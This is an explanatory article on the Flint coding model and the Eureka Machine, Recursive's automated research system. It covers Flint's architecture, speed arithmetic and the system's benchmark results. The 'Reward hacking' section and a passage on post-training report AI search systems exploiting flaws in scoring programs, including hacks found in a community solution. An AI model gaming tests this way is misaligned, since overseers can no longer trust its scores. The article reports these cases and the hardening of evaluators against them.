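# How Recursive's AI system helped design and build the Flint coding model

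## What Flint is and how a coding model is made

Flint is an AI model that writes computer code and runs on a laptop. The start-up Recursive released it on 21 October 2026 by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on the download site Hugging Face. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the weights for free, change them and build commercial products on them. Recursive wrote in *Introducing Flint* that a "small team of people and agents" had built the model from scratch in under four months. Agents here are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps. Recursive also wrote that its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of Flint. The system proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Constantin (2026) reported the release under the headline *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely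 by AI*, which is a stronger claim than Recursive's own.

Version 1.1 of Flint was circulating by 3 December 2026, when Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026) reported that it needs at least 32 GB of video memory. The figures Recursive published in October describe the first version.

### The company

Recursive, in full Recursive Superintelligence, is about a year old. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) dates its incorporation to four months before 20 April 2026, around the end of 2025. The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence is a rival start-up with a similar aim and valuation.

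Press accounts differ on who founded the company. Pratty names two founders, and SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) names only Richard Socher. The fullest list, with eight founders, is in *Recursive Superintelligence* by GV (formerly Google Ventures), a venture capital firm that invested in the company. Socher, the chief executive, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and started the AI company You.com. Tim Rocktäschel is a professor of AI at University College London and used to work at Google DeepMind. Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune and Tim Shi had worked at OpenAI and Yuandong Tian at Meta, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The other two founders are Caiming Xiong and Alexey Dosovitskiy. *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨,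 2026) wrongly credits Tian with creating YOLO, a widely used method for finding objects in images that Joseph Redmon and colleagues developed.

Recursive announced its plans on 13 May 2026. It had raised over $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion and had fewer than 30 staff in London and San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). GV and Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined it. Nvidia therefore has a financial interest in Recursive, which tuned its first model for Nvidia machines, and this matters when Nvidia reports on Flint's speed. Recursive had published no technical results by the time of the May announcement, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In late July Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million, multi-year agreement under which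 Recursive runs its research system on Amazon's cloud. If the "under four months" counts back from the release date, work on Flint started in late June or in July, shortly before that deal.

Recursive's stated goal is "recursively self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in general. Recursive self-improvement means that AI develops better AI, which then develops the next version, and so on. Writers disagree about how much human help the term permits. Tech.eu described the company as pursuing AI that improves itself without human intervention, while The Star allowed for "little or no help from human developers". Socher said in May that the technology he had in mind would take years.

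Flint is the starting point for Recursive's plan, which the company describes as "building a research process that improves with each model it produces". For that to work, the research system has to produce a good model, and the model, or what the system learned in making it, has to make the system better at producing the next one. A single release can be evidence only that the system can produce a good model.

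### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Engineers therefore measure a model's speed in tokens per second. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Recursive says Flint's is up to 512,000 tokens, but recommends staying within 256,000.

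Parameters are the numbers used in this computation, and training sets their values. Flint has about 40 billion parameters (39.8 billion, according to 杨).

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model. Large parts of such a model consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. A dense model, by contrast, uses every parameter for every token. Despite the name, engineers don't assign experts to subjects, and any specialisation comes out of training. 杨 reports that Flint's router chooses six of 256 experts for each token, and that one additional shared expert works on every token. About 2.5 billion parameters, a sixteenth of the total, are therefore active for each token.

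Six experts out of 256 is only 2.3%, while 2.5 billion out of 39.8 billion is 6.3%. The gap comes from the parts of the model that every token passes through. Let *x* be the number of parameters, in billions, in the 256 experts together, and suppose that all the experts are the same size. The common parts then hold 39.8 − *x*, and the active parameters are

(6/256)·*x* + (39.8 − *x*) = 2.5,

which gives *x* ≈ 38.2. So the experts hold nearly all of Flint, but they supply only about 0.9 billion of the active parameters. The common parts supply the other 1.6 billion, and any saving there counts on every token.

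All 40 billion parameters have to be in the computer's memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, they take up 80 GB. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the chip does for each token and how much data it has to fetch from memory. At 16 bits, it fetches about 5 GB per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need the full 80 GB. On a laptop, this fetching is usually what limits speed. However, a mixture-of-experts model tends to perform worse than an equally well-trained dense model with the same total number of parameters.

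Designers choose different shares of parameters to make active. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes one model with 26 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and another with 400 billion total and 13 billion active. The active share is about 12% in the first and 3% in the second, and Flint's share is in between.

Recursive built Flint for agentic coding, in which a model is given a task, such as a bug report, and works through it by opening files, editing them, running the tests, reading the error messages and trying again. An older kind of coding assistant finishes the line that a programmer has begun. Flint itself only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, carries out the commands in that text and feeds back the results, so a score on an agentic test depends on both the model and the harness. One task can use a great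 many tokens, so a slow model quickly becomes tiresome. Recursive advises users to split complex work into smaller subtasks with explicit instructions, because Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

### From architecture to running code

It takes roughly seven stages to get from nothing to a model like this, though in practice teams go back and forth between them.

The first is the architecture. The team decides how many layers the model has, how wide they are, how many experts there are and how many of them process each token. A full training run costs too much to try every option, so engineers train small versions and extrapolate. This only gives them an estimate of how capable the full model will be, which they can't confirm until it is trained. They can measure its speed before training by filling the design with random numbers and timing it on the target laptop,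 because speed hardly depends on the parameters' values.

Next, the team chooses which text and code to include, what to discard, and in what proportions to mix the rest. The internet has plenty of finished code but few step-by-step records of an agent producing it, so labs generate such records to train models for agentic coding. For example, the research institute Ai2 (2026) introduced a family of coding models called SERA, along with a method that generates agent-style training data from a code repository and trains the model on it. To compare two mixtures of data, a team trains a small model on each and sees which does better. It also has to search the data for the problems it will later use as tests, because a model that has already seen the answers gets inflated scores.

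In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across this large body of text. For a text of *N* tokens, the measure of error, called the loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at nine tenths the loss is 0.11. After each batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The team chooses the optimizer, the size of its steps and how the size changes over the run, which together make up much of what engineers call the training recipe. The loss on text that the team kept out of training shows whether a recipe is good. That number arrives early and keeps arriving, which makes pretraining one of the easier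 stages to hand to an automated search.

Many small labs skip pretraining. Willison's *Ornith-1.0* (2026) describes a family of coding models that the lab DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which Google and Alibaba had already pretrained. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) likewise starts from another lab's base model. When Recursive says it built Flint "from scratch", it is claiming to have done the pretraining itself. Other companies' models could still have written some of the training text.

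A freshly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. FriendliAI's *INTELLECT-3* shows the common order of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good work, followed by reinforcement learning. In the second step, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run the result against tests, and Paper Instruments observes that coding has consistently had the largest share of such training. However, a model can learn to pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. A rising training score therefore does not prove that the model has improved at the task, so the team has to try it on new tasks and read what it did. Post-training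 also determines which requests the model refuses. Microsoft AI (2026) described balancing safety and helpfulness as a key technical challenge for its model MAI-Thinking-1.

Evaluation goes on throughout development, but it also has its own stage once the model is complete. The team runs the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the answers. Some teams also ask people to compare two models' answers side by side, as Microsoft AI did. The team has to choose the benchmarks, the harness, the time allowed per task and the number of attempts. An evaluation is good if its scores predict how the model does on work that nobody tuned it for. Recursive reports leading results on "our target benchmarks". A team that picks its targets in advance can steer development towards them, perhaps without meaning to, so tests by outsiders deserve more weight.

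At 80 GB, Flint would still not fit on most laptops at this point. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same 40 billion parameters take about 20 GB, plus some overhead. The rounding reduces accuracy, and it does so much more in some parts of a model than in others. The team therefore has to decide how coarsely to round each part and whether to train the model a little more afterwards to recover accuracy. It can check the result by running the same benchmarks before and after quantization.

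The last stage is the code that runs the model on a user's machine. Its core is a set of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. Two kernels that do the same arithmetic can differ widely in speed, depending on how long the chip waits for data. This stage has the clearest test of any, which is that the model should produce more tokens per second while its output stays the same, apart from small rounding differences. Flint runs in widely used free programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, and Recursive also released its own engine, rec, for running Flint on recent Apple chips.

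An outsider who downloads Flint can count its experts, time it on a MacBook and rerun the benchmarks, but cannot tell from the weights what data went in or which designs failed. Some labs publish more than weights. Prime Intellect released *INTELLECT-3* with its training software, datasets, training environments and evaluations. But neither a finished model nor a complete recipe for it shows whether a person or a program first had a given idea. To find out at which of these stages an AI system did the work on Flint, an outsider would need other evidence, such as logs of the experiments, a record of the instructions that people gave, or controlled tests in which the system works on a known problem.

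## What the Eureka Machine did in benchmark tests before Flint

Four months before releasing Flint, Recursive tested its research system on three public benchmarks and reported beating the previous best result on each. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), posted on 11 June, describes the tests. The three tasks were to find the best way to train a small language model in five minutes, to train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and to speed up kernels for graphics chips. When Recursive released Flint, it referred readers to this post for a description of the Eureka Machine.

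Recursive picked benchmarks that suit automated research. They give a clear score quickly, the score varies little from run to run, and a team can harden the scoring program against cheating. The results therefore come from favourable conditions, but they are still useful evidence because each benchmark has a public record of what people and other AI systems achieved on it.

### The research loop

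The system starts from working code and a score to improve. It proposes a change, such as a different optimizer, writes the code for it and runs an experiment. It then checks whether any improvement is real and uses the results to choose the next experiment.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already published a very simple loop of this kind, called autoresearch. As bhavsarpratik explains in *autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent can work all night on a single file of training code. In each attempt, the agent changes the file, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if a single score has improved.

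Keep-or-undo is weak because it judges every change alone, against the current best code. Suppose that processing more text per training step makes the model worse at the current step size but better at a larger one. A loop that tries the extra text first will undo that change and may never try it again. Recursive's system follows many lines of research in parallel over long periods, which can give a line that isn't yet ahead time to produce gains. It also keeps useful information from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. Each combination needs its own experiment because gains don't simply add up. Two changes that each save a second may save only one second together if they remove the same delay.

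The system also checks its results for variance. Training involves random choices, such as the parameters' initial values, so the same code gives a slightly different score each time. If the system tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best of the 100 scores will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it should, and a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will keep that change. Rerunning the winner ten times with new random numbers removes this bias, and averaging those runs shrinks the remaining noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Recursive used ten runs for its main result on the five-minute test.

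Language models supply the ideas and the code. Recursive's post calls them "the underlying models" without naming them, and Socher (2026) did not name them either in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a 1 July talk with the same title as the post. It is therefore unclear how much of the system's performance comes from its loop rather than from the models. Socher said that AI had become able to write code over long stretches only in the previous six to eight months, and that this made such a system possible. A strong enough model might do nearly as well in Karpathy's simple loop, but testing this would require running the same model in both loops.

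Socher wants the Eureka Machine to automate discovery in physics, biology, medicine, economics and other fields, with access to existing knowledge, measurements, simulations and physical laboratories. He called the system behind the June results a first version. He also said that improving some other small model is "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement), although bhavsarpratik describes Karpathy's loop as a working instance of it. Socher reserves the term for a system that recognises its own shortcomings, can access all its own machinery, including its training, and updates all of it in its next version. By that definition, none of the June tests involved recursive self-improvement.

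### Five minutes of training

Karpathy's autoresearch trains a simplified version of his small chat model, NanoChat, on a single graphics chip. Training lasts five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, the step that translates the code into instructions for the chip.

The score is the number of bits per byte on text that the model hasn't trained on, and lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens that takes up *B* bytes, it is

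BPB = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁).

This is the pretraining loss with a base-2 logarithm and with the sum divided by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. A model with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well.

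Recursive compared its system with autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had been improving Karpathy's setup together. Both started from the same code. Recursive first searched on Nvidia's H100 chip, then moved its solution to the newer B200 because the public results came from that chip. A faster chip completes more training in five minutes, so scores from different chips aren't comparable. Recursive also removed some minor reward hacks from the community's best solution before measuring it. That solution averaged 0.9372 bits per byte over ten runs, and Recursive's reached 0.9109.

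The difference is 0.0263 bits per byte, or 2.8%. Bits per byte also measure how far a model could compress a text. With an ideal encoder, the community's model would compress a million bytes of text to about 117,000 bytes and Recursive's to about 114,000. Recursive also reported that its solution matched the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast in training as the community's did.

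According to Socher, the search took a little more than a day or two. A single chip can complete at most 288 five-minute runs per day, and the system ran many lines of research at once.

Karpathy's starting code already contained much expert work, so Recursive repeated the test from a much plainer model, a standard transformer (the basic design of nearly all language models) trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer. The system brought this model from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte on a B200, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive wrote that this does not necessarily prove that the system rediscovered techniques independently, because the underlying models may already contain knowledge of many public ones, including those of autoresearch@home. The result shows that the search can assemble a competitive design from a weak starting point. But the score was still well behind the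 0.9109 that the system reached from Karpathy's code, so the better starting point probably still mattered even after the search.

### The hashed tables

The best solutions combined many changes, including changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the compiler settings. One of the biggest gains came from a better memory for short sequences of tokens.

This memory sits inside attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The value is therefore the information a token passes on. Karpathy's starting code already had value embeddings, tables that hold a learned list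 of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model mixes that list into the token's value. Recursive's system added tables for pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, and runs of three, called trigrams.

A table with a row for every possible pair would be huge. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples. Hashing gets round this with a fixed arithmetic rule that turns each pair into a row number in a much smaller table, so that many pairs share a row. The sharing does limited harm, because most possible pairs hardly ever occur in real text. In simplified form, the new value at position *t* is

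*v′ₜ* = *vₜ* + *g*₂ · *E*₂[*h*₂(*xₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*)] + *g*₃ · *E*₃[*h*₃(*xₜ*₋₂, *xₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*)].

Here *vₜ* is the old value, the *x*'s are tokens, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the hashing rules, and *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the tables. The gates *g*₂ and *g*₃ control how much of each row enters the value. Training sets the contents of the tables and the behaviour of the gates along with the model's other parameters.

If "New" and "York" are each one token, for example, the model can look up the row for the pair when it reaches "York" and pass on information about the city. Without the table, it first has to use an attention layer to connect the two words. Looking up a row takes very little time, which matters in a five-minute test. Convolution, another way of combining neighbouring tokens, would have been slower.

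The core idea behind the tables was already public, although Socher presented them as a discovery that went beyond tuning settings. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the history of the NanoGPT Speedrun, the benchmark Recursive used for its second test. Record 62, set by March 2026 at the latest, used hashed token pairs. It added the table rows to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, while Recursive's system put them into the attention values and also included triples. METR traces the idea in record 62 to a 2017 method and to Engram, a design by the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

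So the system, or a language model that had read about the technique, adapted a known method to a related problem. People make much of their progress the same way. METR sorted the Speedrun's records by where their ideas came from, and found that ideas taken directly from elsewhere had made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the competition made it a further 1.6 times faster.

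### The speedrun

The NanoGPT Speedrun measures how long it takes to train a language model to a fixed quality. Under the rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), entrants must train the model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text is at most 3.28. A model with a loss of 3.28 gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 27 (*e*^(−3.28) ≈ 0.038), taking the geometric average. Entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. Because results vary between runs, they must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target.

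The competition began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to about 86 seconds, according to METR. Further gains had become hard to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026.

The record stood at 79.7 seconds when Recursive reported 77.5. This 2.2-second (2.8%) gain is more than three times what the students had gained, but it may combine several changes that people would have submitted one at a time. A slide in Socher's talk compared the result with "83 human record-setting contributions", but METR found four earlier records credited to an AI agent alongside a person. It rated the ideas in those four as shallow to moderate, not much different from recent human entries. One of the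 agents had found a bug that people had missed for months.

Recursive measured this time itself, so it should not be cited as an official record. Wang (2026), in a post on the day of the announcement, gave 77.34 seconds and linked to the competition's repository. The written version of Socher's talk reports 77.3 seconds from Recursive's code repository, measured on chips from the cloud company Modal, and lists the official timing as pending. Test conditions matter when the margins are this small. In early 2025, Jordan's ban on a single compiler option added about three seconds to a run.

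Recursive also started the system from an older solution that took about 15 minutes, and the system cut this to about 185 seconds. According to Jordan's record list, the community took about three months to make a similar improvement, from 15.2 minutes in mid-October 2024 to under 185 seconds in mid-January 2025.

The comparison favors the system because by 2026 every step of that human progress had been public for over a year and could have been in the underlying models' training data. For this reason, METR recommends starting an agent from the latest record. No published solution then contains the answer, although the model may still have read about a useful idea elsewhere. The 2.2 seconds are therefore better evidence than the twelve minutes that the system can find improvements.

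### Kernels

The last benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, consists of 235 kernels from real AI workloads. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' shorthand for the fastest a chip could possibly do the job. The system had to make each kernel run faster on an Nvidia B200. A score of 0.5 means a kernel is as fast as an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, and 1.0 means its speed matches a calculated estimate of the hardware's limit.

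Recursive's system averaged 0.754, compared with 0.699 for the best result on the public leaderboard. This reduced the distance to 1.0 from 0.301 to 0.246, or by about 18%, the figure Recursive reported. The leaderboard's best result had covered 40% of the distance from PyTorch to the estimated limit, and Recursive's system covered 51%. Neither percentage is a saving in running time. Two other companies, doubleAI and Cursor, had earlier averaged 0.690 and 0.564.

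Socher's slides break the scores down by the benchmark's four categories:

| Category | Leaderboard best | Recursive | Reduction in the gap to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer-Bench | 0.746 | 0.761 | 6% |
| L1 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 15% |
| L2 | 0.637 | 0.724 | 24% |
| Quant | 0.771 | 0.809 | 17% |
| All 235 kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% |

The system led in every category. It gained the most in L2, where the existing solutions were furthest from the limit, and had a small lead in FlashInfer-Bench.

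According to Socher, the search took a couple of days, and nobody on the team had made a career of writing kernels. If so, the improvements probably didn't come from expert advice by the staff. The result is relevant to Flint because Recursive later used the system to write kernels for laptops. However, SOL-ExecBench measures kernels one by one on a data-centre chip. A gain there doesn't fully carry over to the speed of a whole model, which also depends on how the kernels fit together.

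### Reward hacking

Reward hacking came up in all three tests, and Recursive had to strengthen its evaluators as the search improved. A stronger search tries more approaches, including stranger ones, so it may find flaws in the scoring program that a weaker search might have missed.

A speed test, for example, has to confirm that a fast kernel still does all the work, including on inputs it wasn't tuned on. In a training test, the scoring program has to keep the model from getting any information about the text it will be scored on. Reward hacking isn't unique to Recursive's system, since the autoresearch@home solution also contained reward hacks. If Recursive had left those in, the community's score would have looked better than it was and Recursive's lead would have looked smaller.

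The system checks for reward hacks as part of its own loop. Socher said the team had also worked with Nvidia to look for them in the kernels, and that "pretty much all" of the kernels checked out. Nvidia runs the benchmark, so it knows the scoring program well and has reason to keep the leaderboard honest, but it is also an investor in Recursive. Outsiders can do some checking too, since Recursive published code and other output from the runs.

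### Why a full model is harder

When a score arrives in minutes, a search can try hundreds of ideas, most of them bad, and keep the few that work. It can also rerun a promising idea until luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Even so, such a search can stop finding improvements. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a January 2026 paper, tested a similar method, in which language models propose ideas, a program carries them out, and the results guide the next proposals. On a post-training task, the search found a method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for the standard one, but its gains tended to level off early. Recursive's parallel lines of research and its memory of past experiments might delay that point. Testing this would take runs with and without those features on the same computing budget.

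Improving a score is also easier for current systems than inventing a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, accept that AI can optimise a well-defined metric. They tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique and used general models instead of Recursive's system, but it suggests that good results on benchmarks like the three above don't guarantee success at more open-ended research.

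It is also uncertain whether improvements to tiny models work in large ones. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while Flint has about 320 times as many and uses a mixture-of-experts design that the speedrun model lacks. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* makes no confident claim that methods from this kind of speedrun scale up. Some clearly have, such as Muon, an optimizer from the Speedrun's third record that was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan also reported that the speedrun code of October 2024, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched a GPT-2 model of that size on a language test for $233 in computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. But he expected some of the other tricks not to scale.

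Only a few parts of the work on a model like Flint can be scored quickly and clearly, such as the speed of a kernel on a particular laptop. The quality of the training data is especially hard to score, because some of its effects appear only after post-training, when the team has already used most of its computing budget. If a full training run takes a week, a team can fit at most 17 in a row into four months, so it can hardly use ten to check whether a single result was luck. It therefore has to judge which findings from small models will carry over to the full-size one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division of labour across the industry, in which AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

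## How the system chose Flint's architecture

The Eureka Machine began by searching for an architecture. Recursive says the aim was to make the model faster on local hardware by activating fewer parameters for each token. The system started from a baseline with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, tried different expert configurations and widths, and arrived at Flint's 40 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters.

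The aim and the baseline already determined much of the architecture. The aim was to gain speed by using fewer active parameters, and the baseline was already a mixture-of-experts model that used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. Within those limits, the system looked for the number and size of experts that would work best. Recursive does not name the baseline or say who chose it, whether it was a public model, or whether a person or the system decided to vary the experts and widths.

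### The layout

Local Model Watch's summary of the version 1.1 model card gives the same layout as 杨 did for the first version, with six of 256 routed experts used for each token, plus the shared one. The total of 39.8 billion parameters is also the same, so Recursive seems to have kept the design.

Version 1.1 has 49 layers. Two are dense, and each of the other 47 has its own 256 routed experts, for a total of 12,032.

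The model card also allows a rough estimate of where the active parameters are. Its count of 2.5 billion includes the output layer, which computes a score for each of the 150,144 tokens in the vocabulary. It leaves out most of the input table, because the chip looks up only one row per token. Without the output layer the count is 2.2 billion, so that layer has about 0.3 billion parameters. Dividing this by the vocabulary size gives a width of about 2,000, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next for each token. Engineers tend to choose powers of two, so the width is probably 2,048.

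If the input table is as large as the output layer, the routed experts hold about 37.9 billion parameters, or 3.15 million each. The card's figures for the attention layers then give the following split:

| Part of the model | Active parameters per token (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Six routed experts in each of 47 layers | 0.9 billion |
| Attention in all 49 layers | 0.9 billion |
| Output layer | 0.3 billion |
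| Shared experts, dense layers and the rest | 0.4 billion |

By the same arithmetic, if Flint used eight experts per token instead of six, it would have about 2.8 billion active parameters and the same total. If it also had 224 experts per layer instead of 256, the total would fall to about 35 billion. Both counts would then be close to the baseline's, so a search over expert configurations could have reached Flint from the baseline with only small changes. Recursive hasn't published the baseline's layout, however, and its system may have taken quite a different path.

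Flint's layout is conventional. A Hugging Face configuration file for a Qwen 3.5-type model also lists 256 experts, with eight used per token, and 40 layers. This similarity is not evidence that Recursive started from a Qwen model.

### Why active parameters limit speed

Since fetching the active parameters from memory is usually what limits a laptop, the speed of the memory sets a ceiling. If the memory delivers *B* bytes per second and the model has *A* active parameters stored at *b* bits each, then

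tokens per second ≤ *B* / (*A* · *b*/8).

The M4 Pro, one of the laptop chips Recursive tuned Flint for, has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second (Apple, 2024). At 4 bits per parameter, Flint's 2.5 billion active parameters take up 1.25 GB, and the baseline's 3 billion take up 1.5 GB. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the two models to about 218 and 182 tokens per second, respectively.

So the smaller active count makes Flint at most about 20% faster than the baseline. Recursive says that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models. If those models have about 3 billion active parameters, another factor of about 1.7 has to come from elsewhere, such as the code that runs the model or the way Recursive stores the parameters.

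Using a mixture of experts affects speed far more than the search does. A dense model with 35 billion parameters would have to read 17.5 GB for every token, which limits it to about 16 tokens per second on the same chip. The baseline's limit is almost twelve times as high, and Flint's is a fifth higher than the baseline's. Recursive claims that Flint is more than five times faster than dense models of 25–40 billion parameters, but that advantage comes much more from the baseline's mixture-of-experts design than from the search.

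Measurements support the idea that bandwidth limits how fast a model generates tokens. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) compared two desktop chips, the M3 Ultra and the newer M5 Ultra, on two dense models. The M5 Ultra has about 47% more bandwidth and generated tokens about 60% faster, so something besides bandwidth probably helped.

### What the estimate ignores

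A 4-bit format uses more than 4 bits per parameter, because it also stores scaling factors for groups of parameters, and engineers often keep sensitive parts at higher precision. In Apple's tests, a model with 816 billion parameters took up about 493 GB in a 4-bit format, or 4.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, Flint's ceiling on the M4 Pro would be about 180 tokens per second. The baseline's ceiling would fall in proportion, so Flint's 20% advantage would remain.

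The length of the text matters more. The attention layers reuse the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software saves them in the KV cache. For every new token, the chip has to read the relevant part of this cache as well as the parameters.

Flint's design limits the cost. In version 1.1, 35 of the 49 layers use a sliding window, which means that they look only at the current token and the 512 before it. The other 14 layers look at the whole text. Each layer stores keys and values for four heads (parallel units of attention) of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is

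2 · 4 · 128 · 2 = 2,048 bytes

per token and layer. The 14 full layers therefore add about 29 kilobytes of reading for every token of context, while the 35 windowed layers add a fixed 37 megabytes once the window is full. With about 42,000 tokens in context, the chip reads as much cache as parameters.

The table below adds the cache to the calculation for the M4 Pro. It assumes that the baseline had the same attention layers as Flint, which Recursive has not confirmed.

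| Tokens in context | Flint's ceiling (tokens per second) | Baseline's ceiling | Flint's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 218 | 182 | 20% |
| 8,192 | 179 | 154 | 16% |
| 32,768 | 123 | 110 | 11% |
| 131,072 | 54 | 52 | 5% |

Coding agents quickly fill their context with files and error messages, so the lower rows matter in practice. A more compact cache would raise those speed ceilings, but in a long session, the choice of attention layers affects speed much more than the change from 3 billion to 2.5 billion active parameters. If all 49 layers attended to the whole text, Flint's speed ceiling with 131,072 tokens of context would be 19 tokens per second instead of 54. Recursive's description of the architecture search mentions only expert configurations and widths, so it is unclear whether the Eureka Machine or a person chose the sliding windows.

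The formula also assumes that the chip never waits. At 218 tokens per second, the chip has 4.6 milliseconds for each token, or about 93 microseconds per layer. A 10-microsecond pause in every layer would cut the speed to about 197 tokens per second. 杨 reports 131 tokens per second on an M4 Pro, which is 60% of the formula's ceiling. Storage overhead, the cache and pauses may explain the gap.

The estimate covers only the writing of new tokens. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, so each parameter it fetches serves several tokens. Arithmetic then limits the speed. Apple found that the M5 Ultra, which has special hardware for this arithmetic, read prompts up to 4.6 times as fast as its predecessor. Flint's smaller active parameter count also helps with reading prompts, because it cuts the arithmetic per token by about a sixth compared with the baseline.

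### Trading active parameters for total ones

Cutting active parameters should by itself make a model worse, because each token gets less processing, but extra experts can make up for some of the loss. A coding model needs a lot of knowledge that it rarely uses, such as the functions in a particular library. More experts give it more room for that knowledge, and they add almost no reading time when the router doesn't select them. Having many small experts also lets the router make finer choices, since there are about 370 billion ways to pick six experts from 256.

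This has limits. Each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, which in Flint is 2.3% of the training text on average. If a team adds experts without adding text, each expert has less to learn from. Stored knowledge is also probably a poor substitute for processing when the model has to trace a bug through several functions.

Engineers have a rule of thumb that a mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. This gives √(35 × 3) ≈ 10.2 billion parameters for the baseline and √(39.8 × 2.5) ≈ 10.0 billion for Flint. By this rule, Flint's extra total parameters almost exactly make up for its fewer active ones, so it runs 20% faster with almost no loss in capability. The rule is crude, though. Recursive says that Flint rivals dense models with 25–40 billion parameters at coding, far above the rule's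 estimate of 10 billion. Either the rule fails for models like Flint, or Recursive's data and training made a large difference.

Other developers have made similar choices. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B* presents a model with 24 billion total and 2 billion active parameters for laptops and other local machines. Its active share is 8%, compared with 6.3% for Flint. Liquid AI reports that quality improved steadily as it scaled up this family of models from 350 million parameters. But the active count also grew, so the improvement doesn't show what the additional idle parameters contributed. A cleaner test would be to train several models on the same text with equal active counts and different totals.

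The trade suits a laptop particularly well. Flint's additional 5 billion parameters take up about 2.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, which doesn't slow the model down if the machine has the space. Liquid AI likewise designed its model to fit in 32 GB. On a server that generates text for many users at once, the saving in reading time is smaller. If a server processes 100 unrelated tokens together and each picks six of 256 experts at random, then on average at least one token needs about 91% of the experts in a layer. The chip has to read nearly all of them, though one round of reading serves all the users. The best design for a single user on a laptop may therefore not be the best for a data centre, which is one reason to run the search again for each kind of hardware.

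### What the projection was based on

Recursive writes that, of the designs its system tried, Flint's architecture was "projected to offer the best combination" of speed and coding ability. Recursive does not say how many designs the system tried or how the projection was made.

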